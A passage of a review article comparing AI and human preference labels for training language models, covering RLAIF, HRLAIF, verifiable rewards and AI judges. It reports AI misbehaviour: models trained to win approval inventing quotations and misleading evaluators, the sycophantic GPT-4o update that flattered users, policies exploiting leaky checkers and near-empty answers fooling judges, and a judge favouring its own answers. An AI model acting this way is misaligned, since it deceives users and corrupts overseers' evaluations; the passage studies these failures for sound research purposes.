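| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% (258) | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% (621) | 12% |
| Verifiable rewards | 24.62% | 3.83% (852) | 13% |

Training also made confident right answers much more common, but a user who trusted the model's confidence would have been wrong three times as often at the end as at the beginning. DPO added more confident errors than any other stage, and the last stage, which used automatic checks, added further ones. Accurate rewards therefore don't remove the problem if they never penalise a confident mistake more than an admission of ignorance.

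Huang and colleagues found higher rates of confident error in some other open models. Across five pairs with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the pre-trained versions were confidently wrong on 0.2% to 0.5% of questions and the finished chat versions on 2.5% to 9.3%. These figures do not isolate the effect of AI feedback, because the versions differ in every stage of training after pre-training and the researchers prompted them differently. In a separate test of three pairs without the chat format, the finished models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the pre-trained ones. The paper's tables are inconsistent on whether the chat versions were more or less accurate overall, so it provides better evidence about confidence than about knowledge.

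### Rewards for citations

Citations should make false statements easier to catch, but a labeller that can't open the sources can only reward how the citations look. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. The human annotators were all researchers and had access to the cited papers, while the four open-weight AI judges saw only the answers.

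The analysis separated the effect of citations from the effects of length and content. When the variety of sources in an answer increased by one standard deviation, people were 1.8 percentage points more likely to prefer it, and the AI judges were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to do so. People also preferred answers with fewer citations, by 3.5 points. Two of the AI judges shared this preference, one of them by 12.8 points, and the other two showed no clear preference.

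The newer judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised invented citations, so AI labellers do not reward every reference. But a policy can easily satisfy their preference for varied sources without reading any of them. If these judges labelled training data, the reward model would learn to give higher scores to answers with varied references, and none of the labels would depend on whether the cited papers supported the claims.

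## How AI feedback compares with human feedback

The Tencent experiment didn't include a model trained on human labels, so it can't show whether human labels would have avoided the problem. The strongest case for replacing human labellers comes from Lee and colleagues at Google, who trained the same model separately on human labels and AI labels. People liked the two versions about equally on two of three tasks, and on the third they preferred the one trained on AI labels.

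### The same training with both kinds of label

The largest PaLM 2 model supplied the AI labels, and the smallest was the policy. The table shows human raters' judgments before and after adjusting for answer length.

| Task and measure | Unadjusted | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF's win rate against the starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF's win rate against the starting model | 73% | 61% |
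| Summaries: RLAIF's win rate against RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF's win rate against the starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF's win rate against the starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF's win rate against RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers from the starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers from RLHF | 76% | 78% |
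| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers from RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

On summaries and helpful dialogue, RLAIF and RLHF did not differ significantly. On harmless dialogue, RLAIF's 12-point lead over RLHF was significant.

Both kinds of training made the summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to 164 with RLAIF and 161 with RLHF. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts which of two answers is preferred from the ratio of their lengths, and used its prediction for answers of equal length. On summaries, this adjustment removed more than half of each trained model's lead over the starting model. Some of the lead it removed may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method showed a meaningful improvement after the adjustment.

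The AI labels did this well even though they were less useful for predicting human preferences. Reward models trained on human labels predicted new human labels more accurately on all three tasks, including summaries (79.3% versus 74.2%) and helpful dialogue (76.0% versus 67.8%). The test favours the human-trained models, because the new labels came from the same source as their training data. But even among AI-trained reward models, higher accuracy did not always lead to a better policy. On summaries, one that matched 77.9% of human labels led to a worse policy than one that matched 74.2%.

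Lee and colleagues also read the summaries to look for differences between the two methods. The RLHF summaries sometimes included a plausible detail that was not in the post, such as the writer's age, when the RLAIF summaries did not. The RLAIF summaries had more run-on sentences, and several ended with the question "How do I get over this?" when the writer had not asked it. In a blind ranking of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the two methods did not differ significantly, so the study does not show which kind of label produces more truthful answers.

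These results don't contradict the ones from Tencent. The Google labeller had the whole Reddit post in front of it and could check a short summary against it. At Tencent, gpt-3.5-turbo also had to judge mathematics and multiple-choice problems without a solution. Where the tasks were suitable, the two labellers performed alike. PaLM 2 agreed with 78% of human labels on summaries, and gpt-3.5-turbo agreed with 78% on open questions. (The Google figure covers only pairs on which the human labeller had been confident, which makes agreement easier.)

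The two studies also used different measures. For summaries and helpful dialogue, Google's raters only ranked the outputs, without ties. The Tencent model would have counted as an improvement by that method, since it also won most of its comparisons. The harmlessness results are consistent across the two studies, because the Tencent model also became less toxic.

### Feedback or better examples

A gain over the starting model doesn't prove that preference labels were the best use of the AI labeller. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, distinguish three jobs that a strong model can do. As a teacher it writes example answers for supervised fine-tuning, as a critic it labels preferences, and as an evaluator it judges the finished model. In many open datasets, GPT-3.5 wrote the example answers, while developers used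 the stronger GPT-4 as the critic. Improvements that seemed to come from feedback might have come from using a stronger model.

To test this, the researchers trained several open-weight models on one set of user prompts. Following the usual procedure, they fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained it with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. This raised most models' win rates by more than 10 percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers to all the prompts, without preference training, worked as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing. The same held with Claude in place of GPT-4.

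A simplified example in the paper suggests why. Suppose there are only 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the starting model's around the 40th. One policy is trained to imitate 500,000 of the teacher's answers, and another is trained on 500,000 correctly labelled comparisons between pairs of the starting model's answers. The second policy improves on the starting model but stays well below the first, because the pairs contain hardly any excellent answers. An answer that the starting model almost never gives stays rare unless its reward is very high, and the reward model was trained on too few such answers to score them reliably.

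In the real experiment, each pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the model being trained. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, GPT-4 only chose between two weaker answers, so the data contained no GPT-4 answers for the model to learn from.

The main weakness of the study is that the model that labelled the training data, GPT-4 or Claude, also judged the finished models, using the same prompt and with no human evaluators. In one way this strengthens the finding, since RLAIF trained directly on the evaluator's preferences and still didn't perform better. But evaluators may favour text that resembles their own, which would help a model fine-tuned to write like GPT-4. These two effects would bias the comparison in opposite directions, and the study can't separate them.

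Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback. People recognise excellent answers more easily than they write them, so human comparisons can teach a model things that human examples did not. For an AI model, writing an excellent answer is no harder than recognising one, and comparing two long answers may even take more computation than writing one.

The Google study suggests that the labeller doesn't always need to be stronger than the model being trained. When the two were the same size, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, or 59% after the adjustment for length. For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues had the starting model score the policy's answers from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model, and people preferred the trained model's answers 66% of the time. A model can evidently identify some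 improvements that it doesn't produce reliably. At Tencent, though, the starting model had already been trained on GPT answers when gpt-3.5-turbo began to label, so the labels may have added little.

### When people approve wrong answers

Human labels, like AI labels, should be judged by whether training on them makes answers better or only more likely to win approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with definite right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs.

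For the reading task, the team trained one policy with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, and another with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This reward imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

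They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to decide whether answers were correct, with a bonus for being right. The readers had three minutes and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. In the reading task, training raised the share of answers that people judged correct by 9.4 points with the Chatbot Arena reward and 6.0 points with the task-specific reward. The increase in programming was 14.3 points, but actual correctness barely changed in any of these cases. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers to questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong.

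| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the readers' assistant invented more convincing quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

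The evaluators judged each answer by itself, so these errors did not come from comparing answers. A satisfaction rate based on their verdicts would have risen as convincing wrong answers increased. Absolute labels show a decline in quality only if the annotators can detect it, as the Tencent annotators could when they marked down the answer about the poem.

Later work has cast serious doubt on the explanation of how the models came to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training software had cut each story to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could not reward answers for being correct, and the policy could not learn to answer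 correctly. When they ran this code themselves, the trained policy chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Training with the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when they supplied the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They re-ran only this one setting and did not repeat the human evaluation. They found a milder version of the same fault in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. A limit on program length may also have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

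Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They argued that truncation is common outside the largest laboratories, and said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. But their paper presented the set-up as standard practice and did not mention either qualification.

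The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, at least at the rate the paper reports, but the human evaluation largely holds. Careful, paid readers who had the story in front of them accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. Training without the facts is also a realistic danger, whether humans or an AI give the labels. An AI labeller that compares citations without opening them has much the same problem as the reward model that was never given the story.

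### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

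OpenAI's tests did not stop the release of the sycophantic model. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in a live trial seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

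OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed to the problem is uncertain. They also differ from hired annotators' preference labels, because users were rating single answers to their own questions. This difference matters particularly for flattery, since a user whose opinion the model has just praised has a personal reason to approve, while a third party reading the same exchange does not. Still, the pattern resembles Tencent's in that a measure of what people liked went up while the answers became worse in a way the measure could not capture.

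### Choices that people don't remember making

A preference label is supposed to record a stable opinion. Wu tested this with a method from psychology called choice blindness. Fifty online participants compared pairs of AI answers. On four trials per participant, Wu secretly swapped the answers, showing the rejected one on the next page labeled as their selection and asking them to explain the choice.

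Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One of them had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but was then shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

The experiment shows that many of these preferences were weak, and that a labeller's written reasons may not be the reasons for the choice. The participants also agreed with the existing labels for the same material only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The result does not mean that 91% of human labels are wrong, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary labelling and the participants had made their choices before the swap. The page also gave them no side-by-side view to check against.

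Wu gave 15 AI judges a similar test. After each judge had chosen an answer and explained why, Wu sent it a calm message thanking it for preferring the other answer and asking for more detail. Nine judges almost always objected. The other six accepted the false claim in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases.

The task was easier for the AI judges, because their original choice and reasoning were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first give only a choice, without reasoning, four judges accepted significantly more false claims, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still objected nearly every time, so some models do go back and check the answers. When judges were explicitly pressured to change a choice that the message had reported correctly, the median judge changed it 91.4% of the time. An AI labeller in a normal pipeline gets no such follow-up message, so this weakness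 would matter mainly when the material being judged contains someone's opinion of which answer is better. Wu did not put people under the same pressure.

### How reliable human labels are as a standard

Most studies score AI labels by how often they match human ones, which treats every disagreement as an AI error. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) examined the disagreements. They trained a very small model (125 million parameters) on part of the HH-RLHF preference data and had it label the rest. Its labels matched the human ones only 60.6% of the time, yet policies trained on them did about as well as, or slightly better than, policies trained on the human labels.

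In one disagreement, someone asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The small model preferred an answer that named kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, while the human labeller preferred the reply "Most health benefits, or more specifically, most nutrients?" A large reward model scored the small model's choice higher in 44.3% of disagreements, which made up 39.4% of the pairs. By this standard, the human labels were slightly better overall, with the human labeller having the better label on about 22% of all pairs and the small model on about 17%.

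Only the large reward model and GPT-4 evaluated the policies in this study, and they may share preferences with the small model that people don't have. The AI labeller had also been trained on human labels. The result is therefore better evidence that the HH-RLHF labels are noisy than that AI models can be trained without human labels.

The comparison also depends heavily on who the human labellers are. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated for four qualities. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the experts and the AI judges Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, relevance and consistency with the source article. Unlike the experts, the crowdworkers barely distinguished between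 the four qualities, so their ratings may not show whether a summary is inaccurate or merely clumsy.

On fluency, the crowdworkers scored −0.39, Gemma 3 scored −0.42 and Qwen 3.5 scored −0.11. Scores below zero may look worse than they are, because this measure also penalises raters who rank the summaries sensibly but use the scale more harshly than the experts. The AI judges had instructions to look for formatting problems, and every summary was in lower case, which may have led them to mark down good writing. Probes like those of Mukherjee and Sitaram reached 0.56 and 0.60, so the models again held useful information that their ratings did not reflect.

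### AI judges and experts

Lee and colleagues thought that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law. Two recent studies found that AI judges agreed with experts about as often as experts agreed with each other. In one of them, *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, experts and AI judges marked whether answers met each item on a checklist that experts had written. After adjustment for chance, agreement between two experts was 0.589. Agreement with experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the experts who wrote the checklist had already decided what a good answer should contain, which is often the hardest part of an expert's judgement.

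*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) made a more open comparison, of ten pairs of research reports. GPT-5.5's choice matched an individual expert's 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other only 58% of the time. This does not make the AI judge a better judge than the experts. Suppose that on every pair each expert has the same probability p of favouring the more popular report. Then

agreement between two experts = p² + (1 − p)²

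agreement between an expert and a judge who always picks the more popular report = p

If two experts agree with each other 58% of the time, a judge that always followed majority opinion would match an individual expert 70% of the time. GPT-5.5 came close to that, but its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 54% to 80% because it was compared with only 50 expert judgements.

The results of the largest direct test are less favourable. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) recruited 149 practising US physicians to compare answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. The three general models then made the same comparisons, without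 being told which system had written each answer.

Physicians and AI judges generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, but they ranked the other systems differently. The researchers measured how closely the rankings matched with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. The four systems form six pairs, and (1 + tau) / 2 is the share of those pairs that both rankings put in the same order. The figures are averages over five qualities, including accuracy and completeness.

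| Judge | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 |
| All three as a panel | −0.067 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 |

Reversing Claude and Gemini on accuracy was not a real mistake for a judge, because the physicians rated them less than one percentage point apart. The disagreement over GPT-5.5 is more serious. The physicians placed it clearly last on all five qualities, but as a judge it strongly favoured its own answers, most of all on accuracy and clinical usefulness. Using all three models as a panel did not correct this. The AI judges also rated the systems further apart than the physicians did.

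The physicians' verdicts are also an imperfect measure of accuracy. All four systems came out ahead on accuracy when their answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. Longer answers may have been more accurate or only seemed so. The physicians took a median of about two minutes to compare two answers on five qualities, and nobody checked the answers against an independent standard. Two physicians who compared the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time, not much more often than the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT. OpenEvidence also helped run the study, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it, although those without accounts preferred it too.

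### Which faults belong to AI labellers

Every kind of labeller in these studies tended to prefer longer, more detailed answers. Google's two policies, one trained on human labels and the other on PaLM 2's, lengthened their summaries by almost the same amount, and specialists judging answers in their own field also tended to favour longer ones. Human labels at Tencent would therefore probably also have rewarded the fuller explanation of the haircut. They also would not have given the reward a fixed point at which an answer becomes acceptable, or made a dangerous error count for more than a clumsy sentence, because such labels record only which answer is better.

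The cause is different when people approve wrong answers: they are judging what they can't or don't check. Wen and colleagues' evaluators and ChatGPT's users both judged answers one at a time, and both rewarded answers that were wrong or harmful. Using human labellers or absolute ratings therefore doesn't remove the problem.

Other faults are specific to AI labellers. GPT-5.5 preferred its own answers, a bias that a physician who wrote none of the answers can't have. AI models also share errors, which are harder to remove by asking several models, as the medical panel and Kohli's nine judges both showed. People's mistakes differ more and partly cancel out. One AI labeller also usually supplies every label in a dataset, so if it misunderstands the task, all the labels are affected. The chance-level labels on multiple-choice questions at Tencent were a fault of this kind, because a person who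 knew the answers would have given better labels.

Researchers still don't know how much each source contributed to Tencent's fall in satisfaction. Finding out would require training the same model on each kind of label and having people mark every answer as satisfactory or not. Google's study used both kinds of label and Tencent's collected satisfaction marks, but none of these studies did both.

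## Checking correctness before asking for a preference

At Tencent, the AI labels were worst on questions that have a right answer, and the datasets those questions come from usually include the answer. Li and colleagues therefore proposed checking correctness before asking the AI labeller for a preference. They called this hybrid RLAIF, or HRLAIF, and used it to train a second policy from the same starting model.

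### Labelling in stages

The new procedure applied to multiple-choice and mathematics problems. For a multiple-choice question it works like this:

1. The labeller, gpt-3.5-turbo, reads each answer and extracts the option it chose, and a simple text comparison checks that option against the reference answer.
2. Every correct answer beats every wrong one, however well written the wrong one is.
3. The labeller compares the correct answers with each other, looking at whether the reasoning is relevant and true. Wrong answers stay tied, and tied pairs add nothing to the reward model's loss.

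Suppose the question is which planet is closest to the Sun, and the correct option is B, Mercury. Answer 1 is B, with the explanation that Mercury has the smallest orbit. Answer 2 is also B, but it includes the false claim that Mercury is therefore the hottest planet (Venus is hotter). Answer 3 is Venus, with three tidy paragraphs of justification. Answer 4 is just the word "Mars".

| Pair | Label | What decides it |
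|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3, 1 and 4 | 1 wins | Reference answer |
| 2 and 3, 2 and 4 | 2 wins | Reference answer |
| 1 and 2 | 1 wins, if the labeller spots the error about Venus | AI labeller |
| 3 and 4 | Tie, not used | Neither is correct |

A labeller with a taste for detail might have put answer 3 first. Here it has no say in that.

Each Tencent prompt had nine answers, which form 36 pairs. If five of the nine are correct, checking against the reference answer settles 20 pairs, the labeller decides 10, and the remaining six are dropped. If all nine are wrong, the prompt yields no labels, so the reward model learns nothing from problems that every model gets wrong. If all nine are correct, the labeller decides all 36 pairs.

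For mathematics, the researchers combined the stages into one prompt. The labeller sees the reference answer and two candidate answers, gives each candidate a base score from 1 to 10 based on its final result, and deducts three points for any error in the working. This is looser than the procedure for multiple choice. The prompt doesn't require two wrong answers to tie, and a right answer with an error in the working could drop from 8 to 5 and lose to a wrong answer scored leniently at 6.

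"Hybrid" refers to this staged labelling, which uses different procedures for different kinds of prompt. It does not mean a mixture of human and AI labels, although the survey *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the method as "a hybrid of AI and human feedback". The AI labeller gives all the preferences, and people contribute through the reference answers. Most open datasets include these answers, and developers can have them written for private datasets.

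In a separate step, the team tried to provoke the starting model into bad behaviour, which is known as red teaming. They gave it 14,000 harmful requests, filtered out the refusals, and used GPT-4 to identify harmful answers among the rest, with about 88% accuracy. The starting model then rewrote its harmful answers as safe ones, which produced about 1,000 extra pairs for the reward model.

### What the new labels achieved

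Agreement with human evaluators rose from chance level to 82.21% on multiple-choice questions and by 24 points, to 80.0%, on mathematics. The procedure for open questions, reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries stayed the same.

The improvement raised the cost of labelling one prompt only slightly, from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, or about ¥550 over the whole training set. That is still hundreds of times cheaper than human labelling. The ¥0.35 covers only the labeller's fees, so a team without reference answers would also have to pay someone to write them.

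The annotators judged the HRLAIF policy at its middle checkpoint on the same 240 prompts. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Starting model | Basic RLAIF | HRLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory, multiple choice (of 20) | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| Satisfactory, mathematics (of 20) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Satisfactory, safety (of 20) | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Satisfactory, other nine categories (of 180) | 116 | 105 | 116 |
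| Satisfactory, all categories (of 240) | 151 | 140 | 156 |
| Satisfaction rate | 62.92% | 58.33% | 65.00% |
| Win rate against the starting model | – | 58.13% | 56.87% |

HRLAIF kept nearly all of the gain in preference and ended with a higher satisfaction rate than the starting model. But the net gain was only five satisfactory answers, equal to the combined gain in multiple choice and safety. Gains and losses in the other categories cancelled out, and rewriting, classification, extraction and reasoning each remained one answer below the starting model.

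HRLAIF's gain of five answers in 240 over the starting model could easily be luck. At least 13 prompts must have changed status to produce the category figures, so the gain is at most 1.4 standard errors. The 16-answer lead over basic RLAIF is stronger evidence, at about 2.1 standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that HRLAIF prevented the fall in satisfaction, but not that it improved on the starting model.

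It is less clear how HRLAIF prevented the fall. Of the 16 answers it gained over basic RLAIF, 11 were in categories whose labelling had not changed. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the method generalises. They may be right, because a reward model trained to favour correct answers to multiple-choice questions could give less credit for mere detail elsewhere. The HRLAIF policy may instead have stayed closer to the starting model, since its reward rose somewhat less during training. Basic RLAIF had also preserved satisfaction at its early checkpoint. But that checkpoint won only 51.45% of its comparisons, so the HRLAIF policy had probably changed more than the checkpoint had. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would help to separate these explanations, as would running each method a second time.

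In mathematics, much better labels did not increase the number of satisfactory answers. One likely reason is that the reference answers affect only the labels. The reward model, which scores the policy's answers during training, doesn't receive them, so it has to estimate from the text whether a calculation is right. The policy may also have been unable to solve more of the problems. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, scores improved slightly during training with basic RLAIF but not with HRLAIF.

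After 360 training steps, HRLAIF averaged 47.31 across the four benchmarks, almost the same as the starting model, while basic RLAIF had lost nearly eight points. Most of that gap probably comes from HumanEval, where the HRLAIF policy kept following the instruction to return code without explanations until about step 480. HRLAIF's average also fell with longer training. The gap is smaller when comparing each method's best checkpoint, with HRLAIF at 47.51 and basic RLAIF at 47.05.

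The differences in toxicity are small. At step 360, 0.61% of replies were toxic with HRLAIF and 0.76% with basic RLAIF, or about 40 and 49 of roughly 6,500 replies. The lowest rates at any checkpoint were 0.31% and 0.61%, or about 20 and 40 replies. When the researchers left out the harmlessness step, the lowest rate was 0.61%, the same as with basic RLAIF, and the best benchmark average rose by 0.29 points to 47.80. That rise is weak evidence for the tension they see between helpfulness and harmlessness. They did not have people evaluate this version, so the harmlessness data can't be ruled out as a cause of the 11 unexplained answers.

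The policy still added explanations, but they were shorter. When asked for the line from the *Book of Songs*, it gave the couplet, named the poem and explained the line in one sentence. The annotators found this satisfactory. On the haircut prompt, it added the same sentence about the tip as basic RLAIF had, and its response won the comparison.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards checks answers against the answer key during training, so it doesn't need a reward model to predict whether an answer is right. A common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to the same prompt from the policy and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. If four of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns one point, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones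 0.25 below. If every answer in a group fails, they all score the same and the group provides no training signal, as with ties in HRLAIF.

This pushes the model directly towards correct answers, whereas HRLAIF's mathematics labels did not lead to better results. The method has also spread beyond mathematics and code. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite General-Reasoner, which gained ten points on the multi-subject exam MMLU-Pro after training on 200,000 questions from fields including physics, finance and policy.

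A program can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the reliability of code checks when it describes the checks in mathematics and code as exact and all others as proxies. In an experiment reported in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a stricter set of tests rejected 8.82% of the rewarded programs. An audit of 2,821 such cases confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. The others included acceptable programs that a faulty stricter test had rejected, so the stricter tests were not exact either.

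Occasional random errors in the check do limited damage, as with preference labels. The useful quantity is

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.8, the difference between the two rates. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of experiments with imperfect checkers, training with random errors still works while J is positive, though it may be slower or end at a lower level. The policy learns nothing when J is zero and collapses when J is negative. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the policy can learn to exploit them. In one experiment the review covers, a policy trained on mathematics problems with an AI judge collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty.

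An exact check of the final answer also ignores everything before it. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example of a model that misread a picture of magnets but still chose the right option. The model said that one pair attracted, with a north pole facing a south pole, when the picture showed two south poles facing each other. A check of the option alone would reward this false statement too. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model, reports the same problem with clinical multiple-choice questions, where a model can reach the right answer by illogical or factually wrong reasoning.

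Training does not necessarily remove flawed reasoning that leads to correct answers. In *FAPO* (2025), accuracy rose steadily during training, but the proportion of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%. HRLAIF's third stage addresses this weakness by having the AI labeller rank the reasoning of correct answers, although this relies on the labeller's judgement.

### Giving the judge the answer key

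Many correct answers don't match the reference word for word. A program may reject "one half" when the reference is "0.5", but a language model can recognise that they are equal. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of checker on 2,000 answers, half of them correct, and at least two people verified each one. The program was math-verify, a widely used tool for comparing mathematical answers.

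| Type of answer | math-verify | Qwen3-32B with reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 85.6% | 97.6% |
| Mathematical expression | 75.6% | 94.0% |
| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 99.0% |
| Text | 51.6% | 92.6% |
| Average | 66.95% | 95.80% |

Without the reference answer, Qwen3-32B's average fell to 78.90%. Eleven of the 12 judges tested both ways did worse without it, by 5.6 to 19 points. The exception was a model with one billion parameters that scored below chance either way.

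Those scores are for ordinary cases. The researchers also assembled 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. On these, Qwen3-32B was right 71.8% of the time, barely above the 70.9% that a judge would have scored by rejecting everything. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, reached 87.9%. Typical errors were rejecting a list of values because it was in a different order, or an equation because it was not simplified.

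The quality of the judge affects the quality of the policy trained with it. Yan and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with different judges. The model clearly improved when the judge was gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-4B, but weaker judges could leave it worse than before training.

Current practice often combines programs with AI judges. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a program first compares each mathematical answer with the reference, and an AI judge checks the answer only if the reference is a description that no program can match. For search questions, the judge rechecks answers that don't exactly match the reference, so correct answers in different words can still be accepted.

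An AI judge with a good reference answer tends to err on the strict side. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an AI judge with human raters on legal questions that came with official answers. The judge and the raters agreed in 88.3% of cases. In 10.8%, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, often because it was accurate but not specific enough, and in 0.9% it accepted an answer that people rejected. Errors of strictness are better for training than errors of leniency, because the policy loses some deserved rewards but seldom earns one for a wrong answer.

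Checking correctness first depends on a judge that isn't fooled by answers designed to exploit it, or by models trained to do so. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that even leading models, when given a reference answer, sometimes accepted responses with almost no content. This weakness had caused one of their training runs to collapse.

The answer key can also be wrong, and developers can't count on AI judges either to follow a wrong key or to ignore it. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), researchers gave AI markers deliberately false solutions to physics problems, and the markers often gave correct student answers marks close to zero. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found the opposite failure on factual questions. When researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, many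 judges ignored the reference and relied on what they had learned in training. This helps when the key is wrong, but it would do harm when what the judge learned is wrong or out of date.

Open-ended tasks may have no answer key to give the judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much a reference helps a judge, using balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect items, where 0.5 is chance. For questions with a known answer, the reference raised the score from 0.645 to 0.919. For finding errors in summaries, a reference summary didn't help. The judge scored 0.552 with it and 0.565 with no reference material. It tended to mark true sentences as false because the reference summary didn't contain them, though two equally accurate summaries can mention different facts. Given the original article instead, the judge scored 0.769.

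### Search and code tools

When no reference exists, an AI labeller can look for evidence itself. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave labellers web search and a code interpreter. For a factual answer, the system splits the text into claims, searches for support for each one, and shows the labeller the results before it chooses. This kind of check could have caught the errors in the commentary on the poem.

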